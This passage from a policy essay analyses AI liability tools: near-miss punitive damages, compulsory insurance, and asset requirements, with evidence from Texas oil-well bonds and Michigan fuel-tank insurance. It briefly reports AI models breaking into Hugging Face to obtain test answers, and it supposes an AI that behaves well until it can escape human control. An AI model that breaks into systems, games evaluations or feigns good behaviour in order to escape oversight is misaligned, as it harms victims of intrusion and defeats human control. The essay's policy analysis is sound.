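| 1,000 | 1% | $10 billion |
| 100 | 0.1% | $100 billion |
| 10 | 0.01% | $1 trillion |

A rich developer could pay $10 billion, but no developer could pay $1 trillion. Weil accepts that the method fails for the most extreme risks if there are only about ten warnings for each catastrophe.

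Also, the damages reduce the risk only if the same precautions prevent both kinds of event. A developer might save money by fixing the faults that cause small, visible accidents while leaving more dangerous ones in place. Trout calls the signal from the damages oblique and noisy, and suspects that some developers would consider good lawyers a better investment than safety.

### The July 2026 breach as a test

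The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models looks like the kind of event Weil has in mind. OpenAI had chosen to keep safeguards off during the test that led to the break-in, and the prospect of a large damages award might change a decision like that.

Suppose Hugging Face sued and proved losses of $5 million. To set the extra damages, the court would have to estimate the chance that a similar escape would end in catastrophe. For a $10 trillion catastrophe, the extra damages would be $10 billion if the court accepted one expert's estimate of 1 in 1,000, but $10 million if it accepted another's estimate of 1 in 1 million. OpenAI could argue that its models were only trying to get the answers to a test. Hugging Face could reply that models that break into a company for test answers might do worse for a larger prize. Both arguments are reasonable, but a jury couldn't calculate the probability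 from either.

Weil acknowledges that courts would need better methods and asks safety researchers to develop them. Trout expects the estimates to vary widely from case to case and to miss much of what experts know. A survey of many experts would probably give more consistent estimates than two experts hired by opposing sides, but it would rely on the same limited evidence.

Large awards would also discourage openness, including voluntary investigations like those that followed the breach. A developer that expected to pay $10 billion would have a strong reason to settle privately with the victim and say nothing. Near-miss damages would therefore need to come with a duty to report incidents and heavy penalties for hiding them.

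### Constitutional limits and insurance bans

American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Constitution limits their size. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the victim's own damages would be lawful. If Hugging Face had lost $5 million, a punitive award of nine times that would be $45 million, less than 0.5% of the $10 billion in the example.

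An earlier ruling gives Weil's idea some support. In 1993 the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on a $19,000 loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But that potential harm was in the millions, and the defendant had acted in bad faith. Trout warns that Weil's proposal would require a major change across all of accident law. Congress could instead create a separate penalty for near misses, though the Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

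Insurance could not always pay these awards, because some states, including California and New York, generally forbid insurers to cover punitive damages. The bans are meant to make wrongdoers bear the punishment themselves. This helps when a developer is rich enough to pay the award, because insurance would weaken its reason to be careful. But a developer with $3 billion could lose only $3 billion of a $10 billion award. If the chance of such an award were 1% a year, the developer's expected loss would be $30 million a year instead of $100 million. Near-miss damages would therefore have their own judgment-proof problem, which compulsory insurance could not solve unless these states changed their rules.

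### If no warning comes first

The approach relies on a smaller accident happening before the catastrophe, and an engineered virus might cause a catastrophe without one. Weil also describes an AI system that understands its situation well enough to behave until it has a chance to escape human control. Such a system would lead to few lawsuits before then, and its developer would pay no extra damages.

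If warnings turn out to be unlikely, Weil would consider requiring developers to get government approval for their models, much as drug companies must for new medicines. Trout's fee does not depend on a warning, but without warnings, experts would have to set the fee without even a near miss to learn from.

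## Safer conduct or fewer small firms

Trout's fee would rise with the danger a developer creates. A fixed capital or insurance requirement works differently, because a rich developer could meet it easily while a start-up might have to close. The public would be safer if the start-ups that closed were the dangerous ones, but if they were merely poor, the rule would mostly protect the largest developers from competition. Economists have studied this question among Texas oil drillers and petrol station owners.

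### Two firms and four rules

Shavell analysed the choice between asset requirements and compulsory insurance. His results can be illustrated with two imaginary firms, each of which could cause a $1 billion accident. One has $500 million in assets and the other, a start-up, has $100 million. Each firm has a 2% chance of an accident each year, and a precaution costing $4 million a year would halve that chance. Each firm's work is worth $25 million a year before subtracting the cost of the precaution and the expected harm.

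The precaution prevents $10 million of expected harm a year, so both firms should take it. The larger firm does so without any rule, because it saves $5 million of its own money (0.01 × $500 million). The start-up would save only $1 million, so it declines. Even without the precaution, the start-up's work is worth having, because its value of $25 million exceeds the $20 million of expected harm.

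The table shows each firm's yearly benefit to society under four rules. Premiums equal expected claims, with nothing added for expenses or profit.

| Rule | Firm with $500 million | Start-up with $100 million | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement | Careful, $11 million | Careless, $5 million | $16 million |
| $500 million of assets | Careful, $11 million | Closed, $0 | $11 million |
| $700 million policy, insurer can see the precaution | Careful, $11 million | Careful, $11 million | $22 million |
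| $700 million policy, insurer cannot see it | Careless, $5 million | Careless, $5 million | $10 million |

The asset rule closes a firm whose work is worth more than the harm it risks, while insurance lets that firm continue. If the insurer can check whether a firm takes the precaution, it charges $7 million less to a firm that does, so both firms take it. If the insurer cannot check, the larger firm loses its reason to take the precaution, because doing so would save it only $3 million a year. The policy would pay the first $700 million of an accident, leaving the firm to pay $300 million.

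Shavell proved that the best insurance requirement is always better than the best asset requirement when insurers can observe how much care a firm takes, and that either may be better when they cannot. Cyber insurers relied on questionnaires, so they were closer to the second case.

The result also depends on the start-up's work being worth $25 million. If the work were worth only $10 million, the start-up would still operate if there were no rule, because its own expected loss is only $2 million a year. But its work would cost society $14 million even with the precaution. Any of the three requirements would close the start-up, and everyone else would be better off.

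Shavell concluded that an asset requirement should always be lower than the possible harm. If the possible harm is $1 billion, a firm with $990 million is almost as careful as one with $1 billion, so shutting it out does more damage than letting it operate. But the requirement can be higher for companies than for individuals, because companies can raise money to meet it.

Companies can also borrow against future profits to pay a premium, so a fairly priced policy need not exclude a worthwhile firm. But Trout expects insurers to charge 6–10% of the limit to cover AI catastrophes, so the $700 million policy would cost $42–70 million a year. Both firms would then close, even though both are worth having.

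The precaution in this example makes an accident less likely. In *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, Kim and Koh (2019) found that when precautions instead reduce the damage from an accident, a complete ban on people who could not pay in full can be the best rule. The start-up, for instance, gains nothing by halving the damage from $1 billion to $500 million, because either accident would take everything it has.

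Shavell also found that these requirements tend to do more harm than good when a firm's victims are its own customers, so an AI rule should focus on harm to third parties.

### When Texas drillers had to post bonds

An oil or gas well can pollute groundwater unless its owner plugs it after production ends. If the owner goes bankrupt first, the state has to deal with the "orphan well". In June 2001 Texas passed a law that required every operator to post a bond. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that insurers set the price of a bond based on a driller's finances and safety record.

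The requirement took effect between March 2002 and February 2003, as each operator renewed its annual licence. The state had assigned the renewal months, so operators could not choose when to comply. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) could therefore compare operators that already had bonds with similar ones that did not yet need them.

About 10% of operators would normally have left the industry that year, but about 16% did. With roughly 6,000 licences up for renewal, that was 300 to 400 extra departures. The exit rates below come from Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*. Each year runs from March to February.

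| Operators by size | Approximate yearly revenue | Left in 2001 | Left in 2002 | Left in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | Up to $27,000 | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | $27,000–86,000 | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | $86,000–251,000 | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | $251,000–1 million | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | Over $1 million | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

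The rule had almost no effect on how many large operators left. In 2003, exit rates among small operators fell below their earlier level, so some of those that left in 2002 might have closed soon anyway.

Many of the small operators' wells stayed in use under new owners. Among the best leases held by the smallest three-fifths of operators, 12.8% changed hands in the year of the rule, compared with 3.9% in the surrounding years, excluding transfers between companies with related owners. Boomhower found that larger firms with better environmental records took over most of the production that small firms gave up. Texas lost some high-cost production, but the social costs of that production may have exceeded its benefits.

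Small operators' violations of water-protection rules fell by 33% per lease, while large operators' violations barely changed. Part of the drop occurred because the operators with the worst records left, so the 33% overstates how much the remaining ones changed their behaviour.

The figures for orphan wells are better evidence of a change in conduct. Small operators that left before the rule abandoned about 9 wells for every 100 leases, compared with about 3 for those that posted a bond and left later. Part of the difference may be because some of the most careless operators had already gone, but bonded operators also had a new reason to plug their wells before leaving.

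The total number of newly orphaned wells fell from about 16 a month to 3. Boomhower puts the damage from each at about $120,000, mostly from the risk to groundwater. At that figure, the fall avoided roughly $19 million in damage a year, though Boomhower warns that the estimate rests on strong assumptions.

The number of well blowouts (uncontrolled escapes of oil or gas) per active drilling rig fell by 69%. Boomhower estimated a fall of 51% when using neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison. These figures are less reliable, because blowouts are rare and Boomhower could not link all of them to particular operators.

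### Private insurance against state funds

Texas required operators to obtain a guarantee that many had not had before. In Michigan, firms instead moved from cover at a flat price to cover priced by risk.

In the late 1980s, federal rules began to require owners of underground fuel tanks, most of them petrol stations, to prove they could pay for leaks. Private insurance was scarce, so Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds. Owners typically paid $100 a year for each tank, whatever its condition, and fuel taxes provided most of the funding. The Michigan and Illinois funds ran out of money by the mid-1990s. Illinois raised its fuel tax, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and its tank owners had to buy private insurance from July 1995.

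In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011), Yin, Kunreuther and White compared leaks in the three states over 14 years. After the change, leaks in Michigan fell by over 20% more than in the other two states. They estimate that the change prevented more than 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved about $400 million in clean-up costs.

Private premiums gave owners a reason to replace old tanks. One insurer's base price ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A station with three 25-year-old tanks could save about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them a year early, and paying for the new tanks a year sooner would cost it about $2,700.

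Part of the improvement came from stations that stayed open throughout the study. The table gives their average yearly leaks.

| State | Leaks per 100 stations, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 stations, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 8.1 | 3.5 | 57% |
| Illinois | 6.3 | 3.7 | 41% |
| Indiana | 6.0 | 3.8 | 36% |

Stations closed at similar rates in all three states, but those that closed in Michigan had leaked more. Yin and colleagues attribute about half of Michigan's advantage over Illinois to better performance at the stations that stayed open and half to the closure of leak-prone stations. Closures account for more of the advantage over Indiana, where the data are less complete.

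Another possible explanation is that Michigan began with more old tanks, so it may have gained more from a 1998 federal deadline for protecting tanks against corrosion. Owners with private insurance might also have hidden leaks to avoid higher premiums. Yin and colleagues doubt this, because inspections and site sales usually reveal leaks and the penalty for failing to report one is $11,000 a day.

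*Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) argues that fines fail when small firms can escape them through bankruptcy. Compulsory insurance also leaves the regulator less to do, because it only has to check that each firm has a policy. Compulsory insurance works for fuel tanks because insurers can judge a tank's risk by its age and construction, but AI insurers have no measure that simple.

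### Less encouraging evidence

Compulsory insurance does not always make people safer. In a 2004 study of American car insurance that Shavell cites, Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found that road deaths rose when more drivers had insurance. This fits the last row of the two-firm table because, at the time, car insurers mostly could not monitor how their customers drove.

A firm's finances can also change faster than a yearly licence check would detect. Ohlrogge (2023), in *Down the Tubes*, followed about 350 American companies that eventually went bankrupt. Their rate of water pollution above permitted limits rose by 50% as they approached bankruptcy, then returned to normal after they filed. Companies in bankruptcy are still poor, so a lack of assets cannot fully explain the rise. An AI regulator should therefore watch a developer most closely when it is running out of money.

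Making liabilities harder to escape also raises costs for financially weak companies before any accident. A 2008 court ruling did so for certain environmental clean-up duties. In *Environmental Liabilities, Borrowing Costs, and Pollution Prevention Activities*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) found that financially stressed companies with such duties then paid more to borrow and received lower credit ratings. If an AI law required victims to be paid before lenders, start-ups with debts could also face higher borrowing costs, even without a fixed insurance requirement.

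Firms can also transfer a liability to a buyer that is unlikely to pay it. American oil companies often sell wells with little revenue left to smaller companies (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*). The wells produce similar amounts after a sale, but the new owners are less likely to plug them. Plugging typically costs $20,000–180,000 per well (NBER, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*), so a buyer that can go bankrupt instead has an advantage over one that must pay. An AI developer could similarly sell an old model or a dangerous project to a company with few assets.

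### Telling a safety gain from exclusion

When a small firm leaves the market because it cannot get cover, the public is safer if the firm would have done more harm than its work was worth. A regulator cannot observe this directly, but it can compare the firms that leave with those that stay.

Suppose a new rule applies to 20 small AI developers and eight of them close. In the years before the rule, the 20 firms had 16 serious incidents. If the eight that closed had 12 of these, the rule removed the more dangerous firms. If they had only six, roughly in proportion to their number, the rule probably removed the firms with the least money.

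The regulator should then find out what happened to the work of firms that left the market. In Texas, many wells passed to operators with better records. Risk would fall if an AI start-up's customers moved to a developer with stronger safeguards, but it might not if the start-up sold its model to an uninsured company or moved abroad. The regulator should also compare total harm before and after the rule, because harm per firm can fall while the remaining firms expand.

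Insurance prices can also help show whether a requirement is removing careless firms or just small ones. If insurers charge careful start-ups much less than careless ones, the careless ones will be more likely to close. If insurers quote every start-up the same price, or refuse to quote any of them, closures are weak evidence of safer conduct.

Texas learned so much partly because it phased in the rule month by month. An AI agency could also assign starting dates at random, but comparing five frontier developers would prove almost nothing. Serious incidents are too rare to show whether the rule works, so the agency would have to rely on near misses and inspection results.

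Small drillers are also an imperfect guide to small AI developers. A driller with one well can pollute an aquifer much as a large company can, but most AI start-ups train models far less capable than the leading ones, so closing them would remove little catastrophic risk. A small driller is more like a start-up that has few assets to lose but has borrowed enough computing power to train a frontier model.

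### The same policy for a giant and a start-up

Trout's narrow mandate would require a policy with a limit of at least $2 billion. At 6–10% of that limit, the premium would be $120–200 million a year.

| Developer's yearly revenue | Premium at 6%, as a share of revenue | Premium at 10%, as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | 0.2% | 0.33% |
| $8 billion | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| $2 billion | 6% | 10% |
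| $200 million | 60% | 100% |

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so it would earn the annual premium of $120–200 million in about a day. A developer with $200 million in revenue would need investors to pay the premium. Investors might do so if they expected large profits later, but a start-up that had raised $1 billion would spend 12–20% of that money on insurance every year.

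A capital requirement would be even easier for the richest developers to meet. Anthropic could set aside $2 billion of the $131 billion it has on hand, keep the interest and change nothing about how it trains or tests models. A captive insurer would have the same effect. The largest Texas drillers also operated much as before, although they may have had less to correct.

Compulsory insurance can correct a firm's inability to pay, but Trout does not count inability to pay among the main reasons frontier developers take less care. The reasons Trout lists include racing, overconfidence, the cost of safety research that rivals can copy, and the industry's shared reputation.

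In a 2024 paper, Trout argued that the leading AI developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risks, because more cautious rivals spend less or drop out. This is a form of the "winner's curse", in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to be someone who has overestimated what the item is worth.

Insurance could help by basing the developer's premium on the insurer's estimate of the risk rather than the developer's own. Suppose a developer has $200 billion at stake and the $200 million precaution from the opening example would cut the yearly chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points. If the developer thinks the cut would be only 0.02 points, it expects to save $40 million and declines. An insurer with a better estimate could offer a discount for taking the precaution, but on a $2 billion policy the fair discount is only $2 million.

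The price of insurance alone therefore does little to correct a very large developer's overconfidence or to slow a race between developers. The insurer would have to make precautions a condition of cover. An insurer that could withhold a legally required policy might make a developer delay a release, but so could a regulator with the power to block it.

Trout's 2024 paper gives two replies to the worry about start-ups. First, a mandate keeps premiums down by bringing safe as well as risky developers into the insurance market, which spreads the risk more widely. Second, some scholars expect AI to produce natural monopolies whatever the liability rules. The first point is sound, although a market with only a few buyers cannot spread the risk far. The second is a poor defence of a rule that shuts out start-ups, because keeping out a new competitor does more harm when a market is already concentrated.

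### Scaling the requirement

A law could require less from smaller developers in several ways. The table compares a large developer with $60 billion in revenue and a model trained with 10²⁷ operations to a start-up with $200 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Under every rule in the table, the large developer must buy $2 billion of cover.

| Rule | Start-up's required cover | Start-up's premium, as a share of revenue |
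|---|---|---|
| Same sum for everyone | $2 billion | 60–100% |
| In proportion to revenue | $6.7 million | 0.2–0.33% |
| In proportion to training compute | $400 million | 12–20% |
| Exemption below $500 million of revenue | None | 0% |

Scaling the requirement by revenue makes the burden equal across firms, but it leaves people harmed by a start-up with almost nothing to claim. It also requires the least from the firms most likely to be judgment-proof (unable to pay the damages they owe) and, like a capital rule based on revenue, does not account for models that are not yet on sale.

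Scaling the requirement by compute follows the danger more closely, and a start-up that trains a frontier model would still need substantial cover. But like other compute-based rules, it would not require more cover from careless developers, and developers could reduce compute without reducing risk. A company may also need little compute to make someone else's published model dangerous.

A compute threshold would exempt small models. But if the full $2 billion requirement began at 10²⁶ operations, a developer just above that line would owe $120–200 million a year more than one just below it. Some developers would train smaller models, which might be safer, while others would try to split one project into several. Raising the requirement gradually would avoid this jump. If the law required $200 million of cover for each 10²⁶ operations above the first 10²⁶, the start-up would need $200 million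 of cover and pay 6–10% of its revenue.

An exemption for firms with little revenue has a more serious weakness, because developers could move their riskiest work into such firms. A large company could fund a start-up to train a dangerous model, then buy the results. The law should therefore treat companies with related owners as one company. Boomhower found such ties at about 11% of Texas operators. The exemption should also end once research spending passes a set amount, such as the $1 billion in Anthropic's proposed test for safety rules, so that a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could not use it. To stop developers from selling a model to escape liability, the law could keep the seller responsible for harm if the buyer had no cover.

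Start-ups could also buy cover through a shared pool, such as a mutual or a joint underwriting association. A pool helps firms that ordinary insurers turn away, but it must base its premiums on risk. The state tank funds were pools with a flat fee, and two of the three that Yin and colleagues studied became insolvent. In 1997, private insurers charged $825 to $1,350 a year for a station with three new fibreglass tanks. For three bare steel tanks from 1975, two insurers asked $3,800 and $5,610, and a third refused to cover them.

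Political pressure can also weaken a pool's rules. An official at the US Environmental Protection Agency told Yin and colleagues that tank owners and state legislators came to see payment for clean-ups as an entitlement. Some funds paid even when an owner had broken the technical rules. An AI pool could face similar pressure to admit a popular start-up that failed its safety review.

If a government wants to help start-ups pay for cover, a fixed grant is better than a percentage subsidy. Suppose a $400 million policy costs a careless start-up $40 million a year and a careful one $24 million. With a $20 million grant, the careless start-up would pay $20 million and the careful one $4 million, so being careful would still save $16 million. If the government instead paid half of every premium, the saving would fall to $8 million.
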